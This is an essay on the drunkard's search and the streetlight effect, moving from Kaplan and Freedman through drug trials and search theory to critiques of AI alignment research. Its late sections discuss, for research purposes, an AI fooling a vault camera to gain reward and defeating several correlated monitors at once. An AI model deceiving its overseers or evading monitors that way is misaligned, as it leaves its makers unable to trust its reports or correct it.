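# The drunkard's search and the streetlight critique of AI alignment research

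## From an old joke to Kaplan's principle and Freedman's streetlight effect

The drunkard's search is the mistake of looking for something where it is easy to look, when it is more likely to be somewhere else. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a while, the policeman asks whether he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because there is light.

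AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their makers or users intend. Some alignment researchers accuse most of their colleagues of making the drunkard's mistake by picking problems on which they can make progress instead of problems that somebody must solve. One of the accusers, John Wentworth, opened a 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, with the joke about the drunkard. The accusation draws on an older complaint about science in general, which the philosopher Abraham Kaplan made in 1964 and the journalist David Freedman took up in 2010 with a slightly different meaning.

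### The joke

Garson O'Toole, who traces the origins of sayings for the website Quote Investigator, has followed the joke back through newspapers and joke books. In *Joke*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) connected it with Nasreddin, a comic figure in the folklore of several countries. Nasreddin loses a ring in the living room, fails to find it there and goes out to search the yard. When his wife asks why, he explains that the room is too dark and there is much more light outside. Unlike the drunk, who doesn't search the park, Nasreddin first looks where he lost the object. Tradition places Nasreddin in the thirteenth century, but O'Toole took this text from a 1989 collection, so the story of the ring may be much more recent.

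The American version was in print by 1924. In the *Boston Herald* of 24 May, a police officer finds a man groping around Copley Square near midnight for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. O'Toole quotes no lines that describe the man as drunk, and a 1932 version in a Boy Scout magazine has no drunk either. O'Toole guesses that later tellers added the drink to explain the man's casual attitude to the facts. By 1945, a joke dictionary had a version with the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost.

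### Kaplan's principle

Kaplan told the story of the drunkard's house key in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book about method in behavioural sciences such as psychology and sociology. He aimed the story first at other philosophers. He distinguished "logic-in-use", the reasoning scientists actually do, from a "reconstructed logic", a philosopher's tidied account of that reasoning. He argued that the crucial question about any reconstructed logic, whatever its intrinsic virtues, is how far it helps us understand the logic-in-use. A reconstruction may be consistent and elegant without describing anything scientists do, and a philosopher who works on it for its consistency and elegance is like the drunkard searching under the lamp.

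Kaplan was more personal about this in 1980, when he looked back on the book. He had trained in logical positivism, which held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation can bear on it. The school championed science, but he thought that "in practice its logic made for sterility and its positivism for superficiality". Its members analysed generalisations such as "all crows are black" and debated whether anyone has good reason to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. Kaplan had majored in laboratory chemistry and kept up astronomy as a hobby, and he wanted a philosophy closer to that kind of work. The publisher's description of *The Conduct of Inquiry* gives another example of searching where the light is good. It says that philosophers of science prefer to write about the most developed sciences "because problems are clearer there", and that a student of human behaviour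 gets little out of the result.

Kaplan then extended the charge from the philosophy of behavioural science to the science itself, writing that much of the effort there "is vitiated, in my opinion, by the principle of the drunkard's search". This was a judgement from long acquaintance with behavioural scientists, and he gave no count of wasted studies to support it.

The same book describes a related fault that has become more famous. Kaplan called it the law of the instrument, by which a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". Most people know it from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1966 version, about hammers and nails. Kaplan observed that scientists tend to formulate a problem so that solving it requires just the techniques they are good at. His example is selecting candidates for pilot training. One psychologist will interview the candidates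 in depth, another will give them projective tests, and a third will run statistics on questionnaires. A fourth will call the problem a practical one, beyond a science that cannot yet predict how a rat will behave in a maze, while a fifth works alone on a mathematical model of human learning.

The drunk and the boy go wrong for different reasons. The drunk searches where it is easiest to look, and would move if someone moved the lamp. The boy uses his hammer on everything, and may even apply it to the right problem but misread what he finds. The five psychologists, for example, are all working on the selection of pilots or on something that might be relevant to it. In practice the two faults often occur together, because learning a skill makes some hard questions easy, which tempts a trained scientist both to choose those questions and to overuse the skill.

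Kaplan judged the law of the instrument fairly gently. He called it "by no means wholly pernicious" and cited the philosopher Charles Peirce, who asked what else a man with an idea should do but ride it as hard as he can and let others rein it in. Kaplan objected only when enthusiasts for one technique denied that the others were scientific. Any training brings some "trained incapacity", since the better we know one way of doing a thing, the harder we find it to learn another. His remedy was to teach students to appreciate as many techniques as possible. This works for a whole field, because if enough people have different tools, somebody will have the right one. It does much less about the drunkard's search, because people with different tools may still all prefer to search where the light is.

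### Freedman's streetlight effect

Freedman named this tendency the streetlight effect in his 2010 book *Wrong* and in a Discover article that year, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*. In his version of the joke, the drunk has lost his wallet and only thinks he is more likely to have dropped it across the street. His uncertainty makes the joke closer to research, where nobody knows for certain where the answer is. Freedman wrote that many scientists, and possibly most, spend their careers looking where the light is better.

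Freedman was referring chiefly to measurement. Researchers often cannot measure what matters, so they measure something else that yields clean numbers, called a surrogate measure, and hope it is relevant. It may take decades to establish whether a drug prolongs life, so medical researchers record whether it shrinks tumours, lowers blood sugar or raises good cholesterol. These measures can improve without the patient benefiting. Freedman's cases include Avandia, which lowered blood sugar in diabetics but raised their average risk of a heart attack by 43%, and torcetrapib, which raised both good cholesterol and the death rate.

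Studies of whether vitamin D supplements prevent cancer gave him a milder example. Some researchers measured vitamin D in people's blood but didn't ask about supplements, while others asked about supplements but didn't test blood. At least one widely reported study did neither and estimated blood levels from how sunny it was where the subjects lived. Published results ranged from a 75% reduction in risk to no reduction.

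Freedman conceded that scientists "don't always have much choice" and that the vitamin D researchers were probably doing their best with the data they had. A study that tracked pills, blood and cancer in a large population would take years to plan and a decade or more to run. He almost entirely excused physicists working at the limits of knowledge, and Noam Chomsky has defended science as a whole in a similar way. Freedman thought publication bias, rather than bad measurement, was the main reason studies go wrong, because journals tend to print surprising results and leave out dull ones.

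### The heart drugs

Freedman's main example was a group of drugs against irregular heartbeat. Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs could suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. By his account, they came into use in the early 1980s and became standard care, until cardiologists realised in the early 1990s that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year. Patients on the drugs had more regular heartbeats but were "one-third as likely to pull through".

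The decisive evidence came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, had at least six early beats an hour and hearts with limited pumping ability. The patients had mild symptoms or none. The investigators first tested whether any of the study drugs suppressed each patient's early beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) had suppressed the early beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

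CAST was an unusually clean test of a surrogate measure because the drugs were already known to steady the heartbeat of everyone in the comparison. If steadier heartbeats led to longer lives, the effect should have been most likely to appear in these people.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find in the interim figures that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial the same month. In the final report, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Irregular heartbeat, which the drugs suppressed, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

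These figures make a patient on the drugs about 2.4 times as likely to die, but not one-third as likely to survive. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, so the chance of surviving fell by about a twentieth. Freedman seems to have mistaken a ratio of deaths for a ratio of survivors. Had he been right, two-thirds of the patients on the drugs would have died within the year, and doctors would have noticed without a trial. A misleading surrogate could last so long because a doctor treating people who have recently had a heart attack would not notice five extra deaths in a hundred.

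The figure of 56,000 deaths a year cannot come from CAST alone, and it is hard to reconcile with the trial's results. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cited the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's harmful findings became public. If all of them faced the same risk as the trial's patients, roughly five extra deaths a year for every hundred people, the drugs would have caused about 10,000 deaths a year. To cause 56,000 at that rate, more than a million people would have had to take them.

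Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, used national death statistics to answer the writer Thomas Moore. They quote him as claiming more than 50,000 deaths over two years, about half Freedman's rate. They found that the death rate from coronary disease fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no bump when sales of the new drugs rose or when they collapsed. They calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible in the data.

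This is strong evidence against the estimate of 56,000 deaths from the two drugs in the trial, but weaker evidence against estimates that include older drugs of the same kind. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* gives one such estimate, of tens of thousands of American deaths a year in the late 1980s. Total prescriptions for the wider class of drugs fell only slightly while the new ones came in. If the older drugs were killing people at a steady rate, those deaths were already included in the straight line.

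Freedman was also hard on the cardiologists, who he said "overlooked" death. Some of them were studying whether such drugs saved lives years before the scandal, and before flecainide and encainide reached the American market in 1986 and 1987. *Testing Treatments* notes that a review of the trials of earlier drugs had found no sign by 1983 that they reduced death rates. A pilot study for CAST had begun in 1982. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains in its background section that the research was done because it was unclear whether suppressing the irregular beats prolonged life. Other cardiologists went on prescribing in the meantime, and the industry encouraged them. Maloney complained of advertisements that played down the drugs' power to cause irregular heartbeat, and for commercial reasons the results of some trials that pointed to a lethal effect never came out. *How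 to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the whole affair is a case of massive bias by commercial sponsors. If Holman is right, convenience of measurement explains only part of it.

These corrections don't undermine the example, because its point doesn't depend on how many people died. A small trial of another such drug, lorcainide, illustrates the point more starkly. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose hearts the investigators could still record in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregularities, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, which was true by their measure, but that measure left out the patients who had died.

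### Wrong problem and wrong measure

Kaplan's positivist philosophers and Freedman's cardiologists made different mistakes. The cardiologists were working on the right problem, keeping heart-attack patients alive, but had a bad way of telling whether they were solving it. The positivists could tell good work from bad, since logicians can check an analysis of "all crows are black", but even a perfect analysis would not have helped anyone understand how scientists reason.

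A wrong measure is easier to expose than a wrong problem. Given money and patience, researchers can record the surrogate and the real outcome in the same patients and see whether they move together. For encainide and flecainide, this took about 1,500 people and ten months. There is no such trial for a wrong problem. Work on it may produce sound results that build on one another, and nobody could tell from those results that they are irrelevant to the larger aim. Judging that requires a view of the aim and of what stands in its way, and competent people may disagree about this for a long time. The two errors can also overlap, as when a company spends years on a pill to suppress extra heartbeats and so turns a measure into the problem it is trying to solve.

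The streetlight critique of alignment research mainly repeats Kaplan's charge. Critics mostly grant that their colleagues get results, but deny that those results bear on the problems that have to be solved.

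## When searching where it is easy is a mistake

A searcher makes the drunkard's mistake only if he chose the place because it is easy to search, had reason to think the object was somewhere else, and had a better next search available. A search can still fail without meeting all three conditions.

In May 1968 the US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion and searched for it at length off the east coast of the United States. The wreck was about 740 kilometres southwest of the Azores. The Navy's commanders had been nearly certain that the submarine went down near the coast. Their mistake differed from the drunk's because they were searching where they believed the submarine was.

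The drunk in the joke admits that he lost his keys in the park and that he is searching under the streetlight because the light is better there. Scientists seldom admit such things. A researcher accused of searching where it is easy will usually reply that the answer may well be there, and the argument then turns to where the answer is likely to be. Critics also tend to forget that a better search must be available, as it is for the drunk, who could go to the park. A critic who shows that a colleague's problem is unlikely to matter must also point to something more useful the colleague could do next.

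### The rule for where to look next

Suppose an object is in one of several boxes. For each box, the searcher knows the chance p that it holds the object, the chance q that a look will find the object if it is there, and the time or money c that a look takes. To use the least time or money on average, the searcher should look next in the box with the highest p × q / c. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits this rule to Blackwell, whose solution was published in 1964, and to Black, who found it independently a year later.

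Black's proof uses a graph of the chance of having found the object against the time spent. Each look adds a step whose width is the time the look takes and whose height is the chance that this look is the one that finds the object. Changing the order of the looks rearranges the steps without altering them, and the average search is shortest when the steepest steps come first. The searcher can always take them in that order, because each further look in the same box adds a lower step than the one before.

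Searching a box without finding the object is also evidence. It lowers the chance that the object is in that box from p to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) and raises the chances for the other boxes in proportion.

Suppose the drunk thinks there is a 10% chance that his keys are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are in the park. If the keys are under the lamp, one look there has a 90% chance of finding them. If they are in the park, one look there has only a 5% chance, because it is dark. A look takes the same effort in both places. His first look therefore has a 9% chance of finding the keys if he looks under the lamp (0.1 × 0.9) and a 4.5% chance if he looks in the park (0.9 × 0.05). He should start under the lamp, because although the keys are nine times as likely to be in the park, a look in the right place is eighteen times as likely to find them in the light.

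If he doesn't find them, the chance that they are under the lamp falls to about 0.01. A second look there has about a 0.01 chance of finding them, compared with 0.049 for a look in the park, so staying under the lamp would be a mistake. He should look in the park 32 times before trying the lamp again. Looking once under the lamp and then moving to the park is the best search, even though he starts where it is easy and thinks the keys are probably elsewhere.

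In its second search for the Scorpion, the Navy divided the sea into squares and combined the same two chances for each square, the chance that the wreck lay there and the chance of detecting it at that depth. It found the wreck in October 1968 under more than 3,000 metres of water, though sound recordings had already helped an acoustics expert narrow the area.

### Torches and deadlines

Lidbetter's searcher cannot change q, the chance that a look succeeds, but researchers often can by building an instrument or inventing a method. For example, the man who finally found the Scorpion used a towed camera sled he had designed.

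Suppose the drunk has failed once under the lamp and can now buy a torch. Getting it takes as long as five looks, but it raises his chance of seeing the keys in the park from 0.05 to 0.5 per look. If he has time for ten more looks, searching the park in the dark gives him about a 0.40 chance of finding them. Getting the torch first and using it for the remaining five looks gives him about 0.96. If he has time for only five looks, he would have no time left to use the torch. With time for six, the torch is worth getting, because one look with it succeeds about half the time, while six looks in the dark succeed about a quarter of the time.

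Two people who agree about where the keys are may therefore disagree about what to do, because one of them thinks there is less time. But more time doesn't always favour the slower method. Schneider and Wolf (2019), in *Aspiration, Inspiration and Perspiration*, modelled someone who faces a deadline and can either work diligently, which eventually produces a solution, or try a creative approach, which is quicker but may be impossible. In their model, the best plan is to concentrate on the creative approach while the deadline is far away, when little is lost by finding out whether it works, and then switch to diligent work. Near the deadline, the best plan is to return to the creative approach, because only the quick approach is likely to finish in time.

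The rule for searching boxes also doesn't cover which search tools to build. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt notes that it seems best to build a tool as soon as one knows one will want it, since it speeds up all later work. But people who have worked on a problem for a while have a better idea of what the tool should do, so researchers may need to work without a tool for some time before they can build a good one.

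### Projects whose parts must all succeed

The drunkard's keys are in one place, and his search ends when he finds them. Many projects instead succeed only if several parts all work. For example, a mathematician may need three intermediate results for one proof. Each is then a bottleneck problem, which somebody must solve to reach the larger aim, whatever else is solved.

Suppose a project needs two parts, A and C, and each takes ten weeks. Part A has a 0.9 chance of success and part C has a 0.2 chance. Someone who starts with C goes on to A only one time in five, and spends 12 weeks on the project on average. Someone who starts with A goes on to C nine times in ten, and spends 19 weeks on average. The chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.18 either way. Starting with the doubtful part saves seven weeks on average, because the researcher usually learns that the project will fail before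 doing the easy work.

Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often had to scrap the plan when he reached the hard part and hit an obstacle. The usual advice is to start with the hardest part instead, but he considers this only roughly right, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives the exact rule, which is to divide the time each part takes by its chance of failure and start with the part that has the lowest result. For the project above, this gives 12.5 for C and 100 for A, so it makes sense to do C before A unless C would take more than eighty weeks.

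In one of Steinhardt's examples, the easier task comes first. It takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, while the harder one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Starting with the easy task saves him four hours if it fails, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task saves half an hour if it fails, or 18 minutes on average. The harder task comes first if it takes only two hours, or if he expects failures to show up partway through a task instead of at its end. He advises looking for a quick test of every part before finishing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset might download a few thousand examples and inspect them before building the whole thing.

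Ünlüyurt also gives a rule for cases where solving any one part would be enough. The researcher should divide the effort each part takes by its chance of success and again start with the lowest result, so that among parts requiring equal effort, the most promising comes first. Starting with an easy problem is therefore sensible when the problems are alternative routes to one goal, but it may waste years when all of them must be solved.

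These rules assume that the parts are independent, that a partly finished project is worth nothing, and that there is only one worker. Work on A may teach the researcher something that helps with C, which is a good reason to begin with A. A business that solves half of its problems may still make money. A field with hundreds of people can start on A and C together, and the mistake would be to have nobody working on C.

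### The art of the soluble

Scientists have long defended choosing problems they can solve. The biologist Peter Medawar called research the art of the soluble, and wrote that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve". The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success in any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He didn't count these as important problems, because nobody knew how to attack them. Noam Chomsky compared science as a whole to the drunk under the lamppost, and said it "has no other choice".

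The search rule supports them up to a point. If the drunk could never find the keys by looking in the park, searching there would be worthless however likely they were to be there, and he would be right to stay under the lamp. But this defence holds only if the keys might be under the lamp and the park stays dark. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider, who quote Medawar's line, treat research as a search that takes effort and may fail, and point out that a problem's importance and solubility both depend on what people already know. A problem that nobody knows how to attack today may become soluble after somebody has worked on the questions around it.

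There is also a limit to how much solubility should count. Effective altruists compare charitable causes by how much good an extra dollar would do, and they break that good down into three factors. The first is how much good it does to solve a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources can be expected to solve. The third is the percentage by which the extra dollar increases those resources, which is greater for neglected problems.

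Tractability may vary less than people assume. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance, and few solvable problems seem that hard. A single doubling would more or less solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, but such opportunities are rare. Most problems people seriously consider would then lie within about a hundredfold range. Importance can vary more. If one problem matters 300 times as much as another and both are equally neglected, it is still the better choice by three to one even if it is a hundred times less tractable.

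This argument assumes that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem, which isn't always true. Going from one million dollars to two would have done almost nothing to get a Covid vaccine to the world, while going from a hundred billion to two hundred billion would have done a great deal. The argument also assumes that the problem can be solved in principle and that somebody has a plan of attack, so anyone who makes it has accepted Hamming's main point. It works best for people who know little about a problem, because someone who has spent years failing to solve it has evidence that it is harder than most.

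A researcher cannot justify working on a problem merely by saying that it is easier than the alternatives, because a large enough difference in relevance outweighs any ordinary difference in tractability. If the problem is irrelevant to alignment, no amount of progress on it will help. But the researcher can still reply that nobody has any idea how to begin on the alternative, and the critic then has to propose a plan for starting.

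### Genes under the streetlight

Some of the best evidence that scientists search where it is easy comes from genetics. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes, such as their length and how much of their product the body's tissues contain. Using the 12,948 genes with complete data, they trained a statistical model to predict how many publications each gene had. For genes left out of the training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen of the features predicted publications nearly as well as all 430, and researchers had already suspected that each of the fifteen made genes easier or harder to study by traditional methods.

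Early attention also lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

A gene that is abundant in the body may be both easier to study and more important, so these correlations don't prove that researchers chose genes for convenience. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show certain genetic signs of importance, but received thirteen times as much attention. They also found that the features of genes, together with the dates of the first reports on related genes in other species, predicted funding by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases. Important genes clearly attract research, but importance seems to explain less of the pattern than convenience and history do.

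Better tools don't fully correct the bias toward well-studied genes. Some experiments now measure thousands of genes at once, and little-studied genes often turn up among their results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that researchers drop these genes when they summarise and write up their findings, and go back to well-studied ones. Later studies don't return to the dropped genes.

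In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied the harm such habits do, using a database that scores the evidence linking each of 5,519 diseases to particular genes. They called a link low-value if its score was in the bottom 60%, medium-value if in the next 30% and high-value if in the top 10%. They then compared diseases by the value of the best gene link that scientists had found before 2000.

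Diseases whose early finds included a medium-value gene were 11 percentage points less likely to yield a high-value gene than diseases with only low-value early finds, and the breakthrough came 1.7 years later. The paper's abstract gives 16 points instead of 11, and its introduction gives 2.8 years instead of 1.7. The introduction also describes a smaller sample, so the 16 points and 2.8 years probably come from an earlier version of the analysis.

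Two rare diseases show how this can happen. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which leaves patients with very little good cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They pursued that link for years and didn't identify the gene actually responsible until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and had the right gene by 1991.

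Diseases with medium-value early finds might simply have fewer good genes to discover. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments on mice are cheaper. If many of the genes a disease shares with mice happen to be of medium value, researchers are likely to find one early because those genes are cheaper to study. Using only this source of variation, Hoelzemann and colleagues again found fewer breakthroughs and longer delays for diseases with medium-value early finds.

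The test isn't conclusive, since a disease with many medium-value genes in mice may have an unusual set of genes overall. The scores are also a weakness because they depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene that nobody studies can hardly count as a breakthrough. However, the delay persisted when Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases that certainly had a high-value gene to find, because scientists had found one by 2019.

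They also reproduced the effect in a game where the value of each prize was clear. They put 180 people into groups of five and showed each group five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Players knew that 60% of the gems were topazes, the least valuable, 20% were rubies and 20% were diamonds. They took turns to choose a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and chose again. Several players could choose the same mountain, and each would receive the full value of its gem.

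In some of the 720 rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem at the start. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference. Revealing a ruby cut the share of hidden mountains that the group explored by 39 percentage points. When there was a diamond to find, groups shown a ruby were 56% less likely to find it than groups shown nothing. Earnings fell by only about 5%, because a ruby is still a good prize. The harm done by the streetlight effect therefore depends heavily on whether the second-best find is good enough.

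The players who settled for the ruby may have chosen sensibly. Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which the three prizes are worth 0, 6 and 15, and an unexplored project is worth 3.6 on average. A player who explores instead of taking the known prize of 6 gives up 2.4 on average in the first round. He has a one in five chance of finding the top prize and earning 9 more in the second round, which is worth 1.8 to him, so he is better off taking the 6. But all five players could use his discovery, so that chance is worth 9 to the group. If everyone reasons selfishly, each earns 12 and nobody finds the top prize. If they started with no information, the players would spread out, earn about 14.6 each on average and find the top prize two times in three.

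None of these players makes the drunkard's mistake as defined at the start of this section, because none has a next search that would serve his own purposes better. The group misses a search that would serve it better as a whole. So a critic can show that a whole field is searching in the wrong place without showing that any of its members is choosing badly.

Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 points instead of 39. When only one could, it made no significant difference. The disease records show a similar pattern. A medium-value early find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest senior scientists working on them, but had no significant effect among the quarter with the most.

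## The claim that most alignment research misses the problems that matter

The charge against alignment research has four premises:

1. Somebody must solve certain bottleneck problems before anyone can safely build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. Most alignment research advances none of them.
3. Researchers chose that research because it is easy.
4. Solving the bottleneck problems will take different people in different surroundings.

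Wentworth concedes in *The Field of AI Alignment* that easy work could still be what the field needs. One has to know whether the bottlenecks exist and whether current research helps with them before asking why researchers chose easy work.

### How the charge reached alignment

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He complained that most people in AI safety pick problems where they can appear to succeed. Later that year his colleague Nate Soares reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that they missed the "hard bits" of alignment. One of his main worries was that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour.

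In 2024 a researcher who writes as TsviBT wanted newcomers to know that mainstream safety work is "inevitably streetlighting", though it is better funded than theory and easier to make progress on, and linked to Wikipedia's article on the streetlight effect. Wentworth's post, published on 26 December that year, uses Wikipedia's wording of the joke and doesn't mention Kaplan or Freedman. The alignment critics share Kaplan's idea, but there is no evidence that they took it from him.

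Wentworth wrote that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages, so he took it as given that most of his colleagues work on the wrong problems. For the arguments, he referred readers to Soares and to his own series of essays, *Why Not Just...*. The strength of his claim therefore depends on the arguments about particular problems.

### Failures that nobody can see

One such argument starts from the fact that engineers usually make things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Suppose an AI guards a vault, and its makers judge its work through a camera inside. If the AI learns to show the camera a false picture, the makers will see the treasure whether or not it is there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the AI to report what it knows even when the evidence has been tampered with.

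In the extreme case, the makers never learn that anything is wrong, so they don't try to fix it. They also can't test a fix, because the picture looks the same whether or not the fix works. Further training doesn't help, since an AI rewarded based on the picture gets as much reward for fooling the camera as for guarding the vault. More cameras help only until the AI can fool them all. Wentworth concludes that the core problem of ELK is how to manage without accurate feedback from the sensors, and that a researcher who assumes accurate feedback is no longer working on that problem.

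How much this matters depends on whether AIs deceive their makers clumsily for years before they do it well. If they do, researchers can study the clumsy attempts and may learn something that still holds later. If the first serious attempt succeeds, researchers will learn much less from practice on weaker AIs.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for a short project, thinks people often give up on trial and error at the first apparent hurdle. He also thinks Wentworth is far too confident in dismissing debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find the true answer. Wentworth's post describes an imaginary newcomer who spends a few months on debate and makes no progress on any probable bottleneck. Kidd replied that a proof of impossibility could rule out a whole class of solutions, but nobody has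 one for ELK or debate. He argued that the known objections concern the worst case, and that a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work.

Kidd is right that failure in the worst case doesn't imply failure in every case. But a patchwork helps only if its parts fail separately. Two monitors that each miss one in ten deceptions will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same ones. The vault example gives reason to fear the second result, because an AI that understands how its makers check on it can work against all the checks at once.

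Debate also fits Wentworth's argument poorly. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the case for debate is that helping people supervise strong AIs is necessary for safety, though probably not sufficient. If so, debate is aimed at a problem that must be solved, and Wentworth and its supporters disagree about whether they are making progress on it.

### Disagreement about the hard problems

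Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, objected that theorists' lists of the hard problems all differ. Paul Christiano, who helped formulate ELK, answered Yudkowsky's list with 27 points of disagreement. Kwa argued that most people must therefore be wrong about part of the problem, and that someone who refuses to leave a supposedly central question may spend years on an irrelevant one. He guessed that such stubbornness had done as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to research programmes from 2018 that had made little progress. He thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems.

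This is a good reason not to stake a whole field on one person's list. It is a weaker defence of the easy work, because people who don't know which problems are central can't know that the tractable ones are. TsviBT adds that a critic can reject a piece of research without knowing where the solution lies, by arguing that any solution must deal with a certain difficulty and that the research doesn't.

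Researchers also agree more about which problems matter than Kwa's examples suggest. Arb Research labels many research programmes with the recognised alignment problems they address. It gives the label "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors" to more than twenty programmes, including debate, several kinds of interpretability (research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model) and tests for deception. Both the critics and many of the people they criticise seem to regard this danger as a problem somebody has to solve.

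Some researchers who favour experiments make the same charge against agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, beliefs and agency are. They say the theorists lost touch with real AI by relying on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents, which have unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between their decisions and the outside world. The neural networks that succeeded in the 2010s fitted these assumptions badly. Defenders reply that every mathematical science idealises. For example, the standard theorem that neural networks can approximate almost any function puts no limit on the network's size. They add that agent foundations researchers have worked for years on agents without a sharp boundary, while most machine learning researchers ignored the question. Studying an idealised model may well reveal a real difficulty, but it cannot show how soon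 the difficulty will arise in practice.

If ordinary trial and error is enough, the field may have no bottleneck of the kind the critics describe. Arb Research lists the assumptions this requires: progress is fairly smooth, it is hard for models to deceive people on the first attempt, models learn roughly human concepts, and training them to do what we want stops them from doing what we don't want. These assumptions might all be true, but nobody has shown that they will hold for superintelligent AI. The case for bottlenecks is therefore strong enough to justify working on them, but not to establish any particular critic's list.

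### Where the researchers are

Most of the work Wentworth objects to is prosaic alignment, which is mostly experimental research on current kinds of AI systems. Its largest branch is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model by optimising its output. Arb Research estimated that this branch had the equivalent of more than 500 people working on it full time in 2025. It estimated 100 to 200 people for reverse engineering models and 20 to 40 for extracting latent knowledge. Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts that Wentworth himself works on, had between one and ten. An attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents, covering both people and AIs, had three.

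Arb Research lists no recognised alignment problem for iterative alignment, so the charge looks plausible for the largest block of work. It looks weaker for the smaller programmes, most of which aim at a problem on the critics' own lists. The figure of 500 also includes the teams that give commercial models their final training. Their employers would presumably pay for much of this work even if nobody worried about superintelligence, because customers want a well-behaved product. If these teams were never trying to solve the critics' problems, the charge that they are looking in the wrong place hardly applies to them.

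These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. Its count is therefore subject to the streetlight effect too, and has probably missed some of the obscure theory that the critics value most.

Researchers can also aim at a problem without making progress on it. TsviBT complained that when researchers try to study the deep problems by experiment, they end up doing something else. Someone arguing the other side replied that perhaps only 100 to 1,000 people in the world work on interpretability as their day job, so nobody has yet tried to answer many of the questions. On this view, researchers can sometimes build a new streetlight, but only if someone sets out to do so. TsviBT agreed that this would be good, but doubted that there are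 enough convenient ways to study the important questions.

### When a partial result counts

A field may make progress on its hardest problem without working on it directly. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, sympathised with the view that most prosaic alignment is streetlighting, but thought Wentworth was wrong to dismiss the field. He compared alignment with AI capabilities, where most papers were useless but progress was still fast. Some older language and vision researchers had insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so making them bigger brought no one closer to real understanding. This became harder to believe as the networks improved.

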